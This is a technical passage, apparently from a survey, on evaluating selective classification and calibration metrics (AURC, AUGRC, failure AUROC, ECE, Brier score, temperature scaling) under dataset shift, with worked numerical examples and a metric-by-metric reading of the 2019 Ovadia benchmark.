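The subtraction doesn't fully remove the effect of accuracy. For a model with accuracy a, a random ranking has an AURC of 1 − a, which leaves an excess of −a ln a. This excess is 0.09 at 90 percent accuracy and 0.31 at 60 percent, although both rankings are equally uninformative.

### Failure AUROC sets each model a different test

Failure AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 1 for an ideal ranking and 0.5 for a random one, regardless of the model's accuracy. Galil and colleagues recommended it over AURC in 2023 for this reason.

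Ashukha and colleagues argue that scores for detecting errors can't be used to compare models. Detecting errors is a classification problem in which each prediction is labeled "right" or "wrong", so the labels depend on the model. Two models that make different mistakes therefore have different detection problems, and one may score higher only because its problem is easier.

Failure AUROC can even rise when a model makes more mistakes. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 cases right and has a failure AUROC of 0.85. After a change in training, it also gets five of those 80 wrong and assigns them its lowest confidences. If the five previously had typical confidences for correct predictions, failure AUROC rises to 0.88, because the new errors all have lower confidence than any correct prediction.

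Jaeger and colleagues found a similar conflict when comparing published methods. ConfidNet trains an extra output to estimate the probability that the network gives to the true class. Its developers reported a higher failure AUROC than for Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and Jaeger and colleagues confirmed this. But dropout had the lower AURC on both datasets (0.0670 against 0.0727 on CIFAR-100) because it also made the classifier more accurate.

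The objection doesn't apply when the predictions are the same. Someone choosing between maximum probability and entropy as the confidence score for a single trained network can use failure AUROC, because both scores are evaluated on the same errors. Ashukha and colleagues point out that detecting inputs of unknown classes is also a fair comparison, because the label "unknown" does not change with the model.

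### AUGRC

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, propose dividing the number of errors among accepted cases by the total number of cases, including rejected ones. They call this ratio the generalized risk, and the area under its curve AUGRC. AUGRC is the share of all cases that are undetected errors, averaged over coverage levels.

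AUGRC follows from accuracy and failure AUROC alone. Pick one case at random to set the cutoff and another at random to test. AUGRC is the probability that the second case is an error and lies above the cutoff. If both cases are errors, which has a probability of (1 − acc)², the second lies above the first half the time. If the first is correct and the second is an error, which has a probability of acc (1 − acc), the error lies above with a probability of 1 − AUROC. Adding the two gives

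$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,\text{acc}\,(1-\text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{acc})^2$$

Suppose one model has an accuracy of 0.80 and a failure AUROC of 0.85, and another has 0.75 and 0.90.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors ranked above correct predictions | 0.15 × 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.024 | 0.10 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.019 |
| Unavoidable with this accuracy | 0.20² / 2 = 0.020 | 0.25² / 2 = 0.031 |
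| AUGRC | 0.044 | 0.050 |

The second model ranks its errors better than the first, but more of them remain among the predictions it accepts. It would need a failure AUROC of 0.93 to match the first model.

AUGRC always falls when either accuracy or failure AUROC rises and the other stays fixed. Traub and colleagues consider this a minimum requirement for a score of this kind. AURC, NLL and the Brier score do not meet it. Miscalibration can make NLL and the Brier score worse even when accuracy and ranking improve.

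### What to divide the errors by

A small example shows how far AURC and AUGRC can diverge. Suppose two models each make 20 predictions, with rank 1 the most confident:

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks of the errors | 1, 19, 20 | 10, 11, 12, 13 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 80% |
| Failure AUROC | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| AURC | 0.188 | 0.125 |
| AUGRC | 0.054 | 0.090 |

Model C is more accurate and ranks its errors better, yet its AURC is much worse. Nearly all of that comes from the error at rank 1, which makes the selective risk 100 percent when the model keeps one case, 50 percent when it keeps two, and so on. AUGRC counts the same error as one undetected error in 20 cases at every coverage.

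Whether AURC is wrong here depends on the user. Model D has the lower error rate at any coverage below one half, and model C at any coverage above it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) interprets AURC as the expected selective risk when someone picks the coverage uniformly at random. A patient who receives an automatic diagnosis wants to know how often such diagnoses are wrong, which is the selective risk.

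Traub and colleagues accept selective risk for a system with a chosen cutoff. They object to averaging it over cutoffs because it describes only accepted cases, and they think a general comparison should consider every case. AUGRC averages over the same coverages and differs only in dividing by all cases instead of the accepted ones. AUGRC is the more natural choice for a hospital that wants to limit the total number of missed errors.

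AUGRC is also preferable to AURC on statistical grounds, because AURC gives the most weight to errors at low coverage, where the selective risk is calculated from only a few predictions. The patient has a legitimate interest in a low selective risk, but the risk at the coverage actually in use would reflect that interest better than an average that includes a coverage of one case in 10,000.

Risk at a single coverage can rank methods differently from either area. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), a study of uncertainty for individual classes, describes a rejection policy whose area looked good. It was best at coverages of 50 to 70 percent but inferior at 80 percent, so it was a poor choice for anyone who needed to keep 80 percent of the cases. *ShiftGuard* uses AURC but also reports the risk at four fixed coverages.

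AURC and AUGRC ignore how harmful each error is if they only count errors. A missed tumor and a false alarm at the same rank contribute equally. *UtilityBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models, proves that two systems can have the same AURC but cause different amounts of harm, and that the system with the better AURC can be the less useful one. The first result applies to any score computed only from the order of right and wrong answers, including AUGRC. Weighting each error by its harm would avoid the problem and is possible for both areas, though the simple formula for AUGRC would no longer hold.

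### How much the choice of area changes rankings

Traub and colleagues tested whether the difference matters in practice by ranking 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, once by AURC and once by AUGRC. The scores included the maximum softmax probability, entropy, several versions of Monte Carlo dropout, and methods that train a network to produce a separate confidence. They drew 500 resamples of each test set and averaged the ranks. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the six datasets.

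Part of that change comes from the training settings. Some of these, such as whether to train with dropout, were chosen separately based on each metric, so the two rankings sometimes refer to different networks. When the paper ranks the scores on the original test sets with the same settings for both metrics, the set of three best scores differs between the metrics on only two datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers).

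The clearest case is on CIFAR-10 and does not depend on the settings. Deep Gamblers, a method that trains the network with an extra option to abstain, had higher accuracy and a better failure AUROC than the entropy of Monte Carlo dropout, but a worse AURC. Ranking by AUGRC instead of AURC moved Deep Gamblers from eighth place to third and the dropout score from fifth to seventh.

Deep Gamblers made 446 errors on the test set, and four confident ones caused the peaks in its selective risk at coverages up to about 27 percent. When Traub and colleagues looked at the most confident errors of both methods, they found images that were ambiguous or had the wrong label. Some of the predictions counted as errors may therefore have been correct.

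On 10,000 images, one more error at the very top of the ranking adds 0.001 to AURC and 0.0001 to AUGRC. Jaeger and colleagues tested 12 confidence scores with a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and found AURCs between 0.0052 and 0.0064, so a single mislabeled image could move a method most of the way from best to worst on AURC.

Under image corruption, the choice between the two areas mattered much less. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, both metrics ranked all 13 scores in the same order. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, with the same settings for both metrics, the only change was a tie. This is probably because corruption causes so many errors that a few confident ones no longer determine the total. The corrupted test sets were also larger, with 75,000 images, so an error in the most confident prediction adds only 0.00016 to AURC. In the study by Jaeger and colleagues, the AURCs on corrupted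 CIFAR-10 images differed by up to 0.017.

Among the other shifts, with the same settings for both metrics, no score moved more than two places on tissue images from a new hospital, but one dropout score fell from third to sixth on wildlife photographs from new cameras. The largest jumps occurred only when settings were chosen separately for each metric. For example, one version of Deep Gamblers then fell from fourth to tenth on the new cameras, but it ranked tenth by both metrics when they shared settings.

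### Detecting failures across shifts

Traub and colleagues took their experiments from the benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues, who had recommended AURC as the main score. Three of the four researchers who created that benchmark later co-wrote the Traub paper, which argues for AUGRC.

Jaeger and colleagues compared methods from four research fields that all aim to catch a classifier's errors but whose methods had rarely been tested against each other. They trained classifiers on six datasets and kept the architecture and training procedure as similar as possible across methods. They then tested each confidence score on unshifted images, corrupted images, new varieties of known classes, images from new hospitals and cameras, and images of unknown classes.

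No published method beat the plain maximum softmax probability across this range. Either that baseline or its average over dropout samples was the best or close to it on all data except unknown classes. Three methods built specifically to find errors did not generalize to more complex datasets or to shifted data, and they struggled to beat simple baselines even on the data they were proposed for.

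The tissue images show how much a result on unshifted data can mislead. These are AURCs for a convolutional network, averaged over ten training runs because the results varied so much:

| Confidence score | Familiar hospitals | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.010 | 0.143 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, maximum probability | 0.007 | 0.151 |
| ConfidNet | 0.005 | 0.132 |
| Deep Gamblers, learned confidence | 0.004 | 0.218 |

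Deep Gamblers had the lowest AURC at the familiar hospitals and the highest of these four at the new one. AUGRC gives the same order at the new hospital, so AURC's heavy weighting of confident errors does not explain the reversal.

The main finding also held when Traub and colleagues used AUGRC. No score consistently outperformed the maximum softmax probability, although Monte Carlo dropout improved on it in most settings.

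AURC can also show that one classifier is better than another without showing why. Vision transformers had lower AURCs than convolutional networks on five of the six datasets, but their failure AUROCs were about the same, so the gain came from higher accuracy. Readers need separate figures for accuracy and failure AUROC to tell whether the transformers' confidence scores are better at separating correct predictions from errors.

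### The distance from an ideal ranking

Rabanser and Papernot examine what keeps a selective classifier from reaching the ideal curve. For a model with accuracy a, the ideal accuracy at coverage c is 1 up to c = a and a/c after that. The selective classification gap is the difference between this ideal and the model's actual accuracy at each coverage. The integral of the gap over all coverages equals excess AURC.

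They show that the gap is at most the sum of five terms:

- noise in the outcomes, which no model could predict;
- the limits of the model, which may miss patterns that a better one would find;
- ranking error, when the confidences put the cases in the wrong order;
- chance variation in a finite test set;
- practical imperfections, including incomplete training and dataset shift.

Because of the first term, even a perfect model can have a large gap. If every prediction has an 80 percent chance of being right and the input contains no further information, no ranking can raise the accuracy of the cases that are kept. Keeping half of them gives 80 percent accuracy, while the ideal curve is at 100 percent because it assumes knowledge of which predictions are wrong.

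Recalibration that preserves the order of the confidence scores doesn't change the ranking error. To reduce that error, a new score must include information that the old one lacked. An ensemble can supply some of it through the disagreement between its networks. Rabanser and Papernot also suggest checking for room to improve by training another model to predict the network's errors from the input and the network's internal features. If this model predicts the errors better than the network's own confidence does, the ranking is missing information that the data contain.

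They tested this on CIFAR-100 with three networks of different sizes. Temperature scaling consistently lowered ECE but left excess AURC largely unchanged. Ensembles of five networks reduced excess AURC the most. Rabanser and Papernot attribute the improvement to better ranking, but ensembles usually also raise accuracy, and excess AURC tends to fall as accuracy rises. Zhou and colleagues cite work suggesting that ensembles help mainly by improving the predictions themselves. Reporting failure AUROC next to accuracy would show how much of the gain comes from better ranking and how much from higher accuracy, though Ashukha and colleagues' objection still applies because the ensemble makes different errors from the single network.

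The same difficulty affects their results under shift. They found that the gap widened as corruption of CIFAR-10 images became more severe, and that shift also contributed to the gap on tissue images from a new hospital. They conclude that rejecting uncertain cases no longer isolates the easy ones. But lower accuracy can widen the gap without any change in failure AUROC. For example, with a random ranking and half of the cases kept, the gap is 10 percentage points at 90 percent accuracy and 40 points at 60 percent.

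## How accuracy, temperature and the make-up of the test set move the scores

Accuracy affects both expected calibration error (ECE) and rejection curves, although people usually treat ECE as a measure of the probabilities alone. Model rankings can also depend on the temperature at which researchers compare them and on how they assemble the test set.

### Accuracy inside the calibration error

Under dataset shift, many networks are overconfident at every level of confidence. All the gaps in ECE then have the same sign, so ECE equals the size of the signed calibration error:

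$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,(\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m) = \text{average confidence} - \text{accuracy}$$

Suppose two such models both have an average confidence of 0.80 on the same shifted images, but one gets 62 percent of them right and the other 68 percent. Their ECEs are 0.18 and 0.12, and the difference comes entirely from accuracy.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, examine this problem in comparisons of language models. They consider two models that have the same distribution of confidence on their right answers, with average μ₁, and the same distribution on their wrong answers, with average μ₀. If both models are overconfident in every bin, the more accurate one has the lower ECE, and the difference is

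$$(\text{difference in accuracy}) \times (1 - \mu_1 + \mu_0)$$

With averages of 0.85 on right answers and 0.75 on wrong ones, accuracies of 62 and 68 percent give ECEs of 0.192 and 0.138.

More accurate models can have a higher ECE. *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2020) studied networks that train on labeled images from one source and unlabeled images from another. Across 12 such tasks, the methods with higher accuracy on images from the second source also had higher ECE. For an overconfident model, this means confidence rose more than accuracy.

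### Comparing models at equal accuracy

To separate confidence from accuracy, Yang and colleagues compare each pair of models in three additional ways:

- The instance-aligned comparison keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong.
- The distribution-aligned comparison keeps every question but reweights the more accurate model's answers until its accuracy equals the other model's. To go from 80 to 60 percent, each right answer gets a weight of 0.75 (60/80) and each wrong answer a weight of 2 (40/20).
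- The candidate-aligned comparison has both models rate the same pool of answers, which contains the answers of both.

They applied these to eight pairs on five sets of questions. Some pairs were a small and a large model from the same family, and others were the same model with more and less reasoning. They measured confidence in three ways: by asking the model for a number from 0 to 100, by taking the probability it assigned to "true" when asked whether its answer was right, and by counting how many of ten attempts produced the same answer.

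One pair shows how much the comparison matters. These are the ECEs of two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 72 billion parameters, on the trivia questions of TriviaQA when asked for a number:

| | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 41.4% | 71.7% |
| Ordinary ECE | 0.328 | 0.206 |
| Distribution-aligned ECE | 0.328 | 0.400 |
| Instance-aligned ECE | 0.270 | 0.276 |
| Candidate-aligned ECE | 0.284 | 0.186 |

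The large model has a clear advantage on ordinary ECE. This advantage disappears when the two models are compared at equal accuracy, but it remains when both rate the same answers.

The ranking reversed in 265 of 720 cases, or 37 percent, across all pairs, question sets, confidence methods and comparisons, with both ECE and the Brier score. Some of these reversals could be due to chance, since two of the question sets had only about 200 questions. When Yang and colleagues resampled the questions 2,000 times, 122 of the 265 rankings stayed reversed in at least 95 percent of the samples. Reversals were much rarer when the models' accuracies differed by less than 10 percentage points, but above that, they did not keep getting more common as the difference grew.

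Image classification methods often differ in accuracy by less than this. In experiments by Ashukha and colleagues, an ensemble of ten networks was 3 points more accurate than a single network on ImageNet. Reversals should therefore be less common between such methods than between small and large language models. But if both methods are overconfident throughout, a 3-point difference in accuracy can still account for most of a 0.03 difference in ECE.

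### When a reversal occurs, and whether it should count

For the Brier score, Yang and colleagues derive the exact condition for a reversal. They use only the confidence c in the chosen answer, so a right answer costs (1 − c)² and a wrong one c². Write L₁ and L₀ for the stronger model's average loss on its right and wrong answers. If the target is the weaker model's accuracy, their condition simplifies to

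$$\text{raw advantage} = \text{advantage at equal accuracy} + (\text{difference in accuracy}) \times (L_0 - L_1)$$

Here "advantage" means how much lower the stronger model's Brier score is. The ranking reverses when the stronger model is worse at equal accuracy but the last term outweighs this.

Suppose the weaker model is right 60 percent of the time and always has a confidence of 0.8, while the stronger one is right 90 percent of the time and always has a confidence of 0.9. Their scores are 0.28 and 0.09, so the stronger model's raw advantage is 0.19. Reweighted to 60 percent accuracy, the stronger model scores 0.33, which is 0.05 worse than the weaker model. The last term, which accounts for the difference in accuracy, is 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.24, and adding the two gives the raw advantage, −0.05 + 0.24 = 0.19.

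However, the stronger model in this example was perfectly calibrated. It looks overconfident only because the reweighting increased the weight of its errors and left its confidence at 0.9. The same happens to any calibrated model reweighted to a lower accuracy. The method assumes that a model's confidence on right and on wrong answers would stay the same if it made more mistakes, but a calibrated model would become less confident on harder questions. The instance-aligned comparison has a similar problem because it discards many questions that only the stronger model got right. In the TriviaQA example, the large model's implied accuracy on the retained questions is about 60 percent, down from 72.

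A more basic objection to controlling for accuracy is that accuracy is part of what a user wants. In the earlier example, predictions made with 0.80 confidence are right 68 percent of the time with one model and 62 percent with the other. The first model's probabilities are closer to the truth, so they will mislead users less.

The right comparison depends on the claim. Ordinary ECE is appropriate for choosing a model to use, since the user gets its accuracy and confidence together. A claim that larger models' confidence better indicates when they are wrong needs evidence that higher accuracy alone couldn't produce. Yang and colleagues' comparisons are an imperfect test for such evidence. The researchers present their method as a supplement to ECE and the Brier score. Even without that method, reporting accuracy and average confidence alongside ECE lets readers see which of the two explains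 a difference in ECE.

### Comparing models at their best temperature

A method can also lose a comparison only because it is uniformly overconfident or underconfident, which a single temperature would fix. Ashukha and colleagues therefore argue that log-likelihoods are comparable only at each method's optimal temperature. They call the log-likelihood at that temperature the calibrated log-likelihood. Its negative is the NLL after temperature scaling, for which lower is better.

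Setting aside part of the training set to choose the temperature would leave less data for training and make the results hard to compare with published ones. Ashukha and colleagues instead use what they call test-time cross-validation:

1. They split the test set at random into two halves.
2. They fit the temperature on each half and compute the score on the other.
3. They repeat this with five random splits and average the results.

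They used the procedure to compare deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference and several other ways of averaging predictions, with four network designs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and one on ImageNet. Giving every method its best temperature changed some of the rankings. On CIFAR-100, deep ensembles moved into first place for two of the designs. On CIFAR-10, the apparent lead of dropout and variational inference over a single network nearly vanished for three of the four.

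The clearest case involves test-time augmentation on ImageNet, in which each network in the ensemble sees a different random crop of the image, sometimes mirrored. This made deep ensembles more accurate but worsened their NLL before temperature scaling. Ashukha and colleagues trace the problem to the extreme crops that are customary on ImageNet. Milder crops avoided it. After temperature scaling, the NLLs were:

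| Networks in the ensemble | Without augmentation | With augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.823 | 0.855 |
| 10 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| 50 | 0.788 | 0.739 |

Augmentation therefore makes an ensemble of ten or more networks look worse before temperature scaling and better after it. An ensemble of five is still worse with augmentation after scaling, so the wrong temperature was not the only problem.

The calibrated log-likelihood depends strongly on accuracy, with a correlation above 0.95 in these experiments, compared with above 0.86 for the unadjusted version. The correlation is higher because temperature scaling removes a part of the loss that has little to do with accuracy. The score is useful for finding the best system after recalibration, but it can't show which method gives good probabilities without it.

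### Source temperature and target temperature

Ashukha and colleagues limit their advice to test data from the same distribution as the training data. In that case, the best temperature is nearly the same for any large sample, so it matters little which sample the labels come from. Under shift, a temperature fitted on data like the training set can differ greatly from one fitted on the shifted data. *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift* (2023) attributes this to difficulty, since shifted test sets are usually harder than the calibration data and so need a different adjustment.

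The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose two networks for a two-class problem have each had their temperature fitted on source data. On shifted images, each gives all its predictions the same confidence:

| | Network P | Network Q |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on shifted images | 70% | 66% |
| Confidence with the source temperature | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| NLL with the source temperature | 0.726 | 0.666 |
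| NLL with the target temperature | 0.611 | 0.641 |

Q scores better than P with the source temperature because Q is less overconfident. The target temperature lowers each network's confidence to match its accuracy, and P then scores better because it makes fewer mistakes.

The source temperature is the right choice for judging systems as people would deploy them, without labels from the new setting. For a fair comparison, every method needs its temperature fitted on the same source data. Scaling the single network but not the ensemble would mix the effects of averaging and recalibration.

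The target temperature shows how much of the loss a single adjustment could recover. In the example, that is 0.115 for P and 0.025 for Q, so collecting labels from the new setting would be much more worthwhile for P. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) uses a calibrator fitted on labeled target data as a gold standard for methods that don't have such labels. The score after this fitting is a fair measure of deployed performance only if the user would have those labels too. The labels used for fitting should also be separate from those used for scoring, which test-time cross-validation on the shifted data would ensure. Fitting a new temperature for every type and severity of corruption also assumes that the user knows how each image is corrupted and how severely.

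Developers can also prepare for shift without target labels. Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures, unrelated to any of their tasks, to the source data used for calibration. With about one texture for every ten ordinary images, single networks were better calibrated under shift on all eight tasks, but often worse on unshifted data. The ranking of recalibration methods can therefore depend on whether the test set is shifted.

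For an ensemble, the result also depends on whether the temperature is fitted before or after averaging. Roschewitz and colleagues found that scaling each network first gave a lower ECE on shifted data, while scaling the averaged prediction gave a lower ECE on unshifted data for five of the eight tasks. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) recommends a single temperature for the whole ensemble. In its CIFAR-10 experiment, scaling each network separately improved the individual networks' calibration but raised the ensemble's ECE. The order probably matters because averaging calibrated networks makes the ensemble underconfident, which worsens calibration on unshifted data but offsets some of the overconfidence that shift causes.

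### Class frequencies change the meaning of a Brier score

The same Brier score can be good on one dataset and poor on another because its uncertainty term depends on how common each class is. Suppose a classifier is right for 80 percent of sick patients and 80 percent of healthy ones, always with a confidence of 0.8. It scores 0.16 both at a hospital where half the patients are sick and at a clinic where one in ten is. Always predicting the share of sick patients would score 0.25 at the hospital and 0.09 at the clinic, so the classifier does better than that baseline at the hospital and worse at the clinic (lower scores are better).

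| | Hospital | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| True calibration error of the confidence | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Brier score of always reporting the class frequencies | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Brier score after perfect recalibration | 0.32 | 0.15 |

Compared with a forecast that gives every patient the same probability, the classifier does much better at the hospital but much worse at the clinic, even though its accuracy, calibration error and Brier score are the same at both. At the clinic, only 31 percent of the patients it gives a 0.8 probability of being sick are actually sick. The calibration error of the confidence does not reflect this because the classifier is underconfident about the patients it calls healthy, and the two errors cancel.

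An unchanged Brier score under shift therefore doesn't show that a model handles the shift well. The constant forecast also has a lower NLL at the clinic (0.33) than at the hospital (0.69). Reporting the constant forecast's score for each test set makes the values easier to interpret.

### Averaging over corruptions or pooling the cases

When a benchmark has many corrupted versions of a test set, researchers can either compute a score for each version and average the scores, or pool all the cases and compute one score. For accuracy, NLL and the Brier score, both methods give the same result if the versions are equally large, because each of these scores is an average over cases. For ECE and rejection curves, the results can differ a great deal.

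Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.8 on every image and classifies 90 percent of the clean images and 70 percent of the corrupted ones correctly. Its ECE is 0.10 on each set, so the average is 0.10. If the sets are equally large, the pooled ECE is zero, because underconfidence on the clean images cancels overconfidence on the corrupted ones. With the same bins, pooling never gives a higher ECE than averaging. The pooled value is correct for a user who receives both kinds of image in equal numbers and can't tell them apart, but misleading for someone whose camera always produces corrupted ones.

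Pooling can also make a model's rejection curve look better than its curves on the separate sets. Suppose a model is right on 95 percent of clean images and 55 percent of corrupted ones, and is less confident on every corrupted image than on any clean one. Suppose also that its confidence is unrelated to its errors within each set. With equal numbers of both, pooled accuracy is 75 percent, and rejecting the less confident half removes all the corrupted images and raises accuracy to 95 percent. Failure AUROC is 0.5 within each set but 0.77 on the pooled set.

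The pooled curve usefully measures whether confidence can distinguish corrupted images from clean ones in a mixed stream, but the benefit of rejecting images depends on the mixture. If only a tenth of the images were corrupted, rejecting that tenth would raise accuracy from 91 to 95 percent. Rejection would not help at all if every image were corrupted, as the separate curves show, since both are flat.

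An average over corruptions also depends on how they are weighted. Giving each of the 15 ImageNet corruption types equal weight is convenient for a benchmark, but few users encounter snow, motion blur and JPEG artifacts equally often. Changing the weights can reverse the ranking of two models even when their scores on each corruption type stay the same.

### What unlabeled data can and cannot show

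After deployment, users often have plenty of shifted inputs but no labels for them. They can still compute the average confidence, the entropy of the predictions and the share of cases below a cutoff. NLL, the Brier score, ECE and rejection curves all require labels, so estimating them without labels requires an assumption about the shift. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) calls the problem underspecified without such an assumption.

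The disease classifier can produce the same outputs at different levels of accuracy. At the hospital, it labels half of the patients sick. Suppose that at a new site it labels only 26 percent sick. This could happen because one patient in ten there is sick and the classifier works as before, with an accuracy of 80 percent. It could also happen because half the patients are still sick, but a different scanner makes the classifier miss most of them. If it detects 40 percent of the sick and correctly labels 88 percent of the healthy, its accuracy is only 64 percent.

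### Importance weighting under covariate shift

Under covariate shift in the strict sense, the inputs change but the probability of each class for a given input stays the same. Labeled source cases can then stand in for target cases after reweighting. If p(x) and q(x) are the densities of the source and target inputs, then

$$E_{\text{target}}[\text{loss}] = E_{\text{source}}\left[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\text{loss}\right]$$

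Suppose 80 percent of the source images show daytime scenes and 20 percent show night scenes, and the target data has the reverse proportions. Each daytime image then gets a weight of 0.25 and each night image a weight of 4. If the average loss is 0.2 on daytime images and 0.8 on night images, the source average is 0.32 and the weighted average is 0.68, which is the correct value for the target data. The method works directly for NLL and the Brier score. For ECE, the weights have to be used when computing each bin's accuracy and average confidence.

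The density ratio is usually unknown, so Wang and colleagues estimate it by training a second classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs. With equal numbers of both, an input's weight is the probability that it comes from the target data divided by the probability that it comes from the source data. Errors in these probabilities bias the estimated score and matter more when the weights can be large.

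Large weights also make the estimate noisier, because it depends on a few cases. In the day and night example, 10,000 labeled source images give about as much information as 3,100 equally weighted ones. If the source data contained no night images, no weights could make up for their absence. Most tests with synthetic corruption have this problem. The source data contain no artificial fog, for example, so a good second classifier separates the two sets almost perfectly and gives every source image a weight near zero.

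*Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) tries to keep the weights bounded by learning features that look alike in both sets, an approach it presents as a heuristic. The same feature values can still go with different classes in the two sets, so matching features alone don't guarantee a correct estimate.

A model can stay calibrated under covariate shift without any correction. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) prove in *Expectation Consistency Loss* that this depends only on whether, among inputs that receive the same predicted probabilities, the average true probability of each class is the same in the source and target data. In their example, the source inputs center on −0.5 and the target inputs on 0.5, but x and −x always have the same true probability and the same prediction, so the calibration error doesn't change.

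Dong and colleagues turn this condition into a training method that needs no target labels. The method replaces the unknown true probabilities with the outputs of an additional classifier trained on source labels. This avoids large weights, but the result depends on how accurate that classifier is on shifted inputs.

### Correcting for changed class frequencies

Label shift is the opposite assumption, that the class frequencies change but each class looks the same as before. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a pneumonia outbreak, in which more people have the disease but its symptoms stay the same. Every class in the target data must also occur in the source data.

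If the site where the classifier calls 26 percent of patients sick meets this assumption, the share who are actually sick, π, follows from the classifier's known error rates:

$$0.8\,\pi + 0.2\,(1-\pi) = 0.26, \qquad \pi = 0.10$$

Sick patients make up 50 percent of the source data and 10 percent of the target data, so each labeled sick patient in the source data gets a weight of 0.2 and each healthy one a weight of 1.8. Among the source patients whom the classifier called sick, 80 percent were sick, and weighting reduces this to 31 percent. The calibration error of the predicted disease probability is 0.26, calculated without any labels from the new site.

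Popordanoska and colleagues use weights of this kind to estimate calibration error with any number of classes. They tested the method on image datasets whose class frequencies they had changed, and found the estimates reliable across network depths and shift strengths. The estimates were closer to the true calibration error when they used the actual class frequencies instead of estimated ones, so some of the remaining error comes from estimating the weights. The same weights can also correct the predictions. In an example from *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021), recalibration with estimated weights worked almost as well as with the true ones.

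Choosing the wrong assumption can lead to large errors. Assuming covariate shift would mean that a patient whom the classifier calls sick still has an 80 percent chance of being sick, so importance weighting would put the calibration error at zero instead of 0.26. If the new scanner were the real cause, the label-shift calculation would put the share of sick patients at 10 percent when it is actually 50 percent. Neither assumption holds exactly for the wildlife cameras and many medical datasets, because both the class frequencies and the appearance of the images change.

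### A small labeled sample

If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, and only the accuracy requires labels. Some methods therefore estimate accuracy from unlabeled data and adjust the confidence to match. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) proposes such a correction for networks that classify the nodes of a graph, and acknowledges that the correction is only as reliable as its accuracy estimate.

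Labeling a random sample of the target data removes the need to assume anything about the shift. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026), which studies a related way of expressing uncertainty, recommends doing this unless there is evidence for a specific kind of shift. With 200 labels and an accuracy near 65 percent, the estimated accuracy is within about 7 percentage points of the true value 95 percent of the time. That is precise enough to detect an overconfidence of 0.20, but not to compare two models whose calibration errors differ by 0.03.

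## The 2019 dataset-shift benchmark, read metric by metric

Tests of uncertainty methods under dataset shift usually follow a 2019 benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues, who scored seven methods on increasingly shifted data with several metrics. Their appendix lists many of the values, so readers can check how far the study's conclusions depend on the metric.

### Seven methods and graded shifts

The methods were a single network, the same network with temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference, a deep ensemble of ten networks, and two variants that use less computation by applying dropout or variational inference only to the last layer. Ovadia and colleagues fitted the temperature on unshifted validation data. Except on ImageNet, they also tuned each method's settings to maximize log-likelihood on held-out data. They chose log-likelihood over accuracy because it is a proper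 score.

Four of the datasets have shifts that leave the true label intact:

- MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, which they rotated or moved sideways by increasing amounts.
- CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with 16 types of corruption at five levels of severity, or 80 corrupted versions of each test set. The types include Gaussian blur, which is not among the 15 standard ones.
- Criteo, a dataset of online adverts, where the model predicts from 13 numerical and 26 categorical features whether someone clicked. To create a shift, they replaced each categorical value with a random token at a fixed probability, and raised that probability for stronger shifts. This roughly imitates how tokens appear and disappear over time.

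The benchmark also includes newsgroup posts and bacterial DNA from classes missing from the training data. For these, it mixes inputs from known and unknown classes and reports the accuracy of predictions whose confidence is above a cutoff.

### The case for ensembles

Ovadia and colleagues concluded that deep ensembles do best on most metrics and are more robust to shift than the alternatives. They also found that good calibration on unshifted data usually doesn't carry over to shifted data. Temperature scaling worked well under mild shift, but methods that average over several networks did clearly better as the shift grew.

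The appendix tables largely support the first conclusion. They give the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the Brier score, negative log-likelihood (NLL) and expected calibration error (ECE) over the shifted versions of CIFAR-10, ImageNet and Criteo. Ensembles have the lowest value in 20 of these 27 comparisons. Six of the seven exceptions are for ECE, and dropout has the lowest value in five of those six. The seventh is the Brier score at the 75th percentile on Criteo, where dropout is also lowest. Support for ensembles is much weaker on ECE alone, where they have the lowest value in only three of nine comparisons.

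A reviewer of the paper by Ovadia and colleagues called the accuracy comparison with ensembles unfair and asked whether the ensembles' advantage came from having more parameters. In the published version, doubling the number of filters in the single network and in the dropout network didn't improve accuracy or calibration under medium or strong shift. This only partly answers the reviewer, because doubling the filters roughly quadruples the parameters, while an ensemble of ten has ten times as many.

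The ranking is based on networks of its time. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) later found that the calibration of some newer architectures deteriorates more slowly under shift. Roschewitz and colleagues have since found that fine-tuned foundation models are better calibrated than networks trained from scratch, although ensembling still helps both.

### Two traps in the tables

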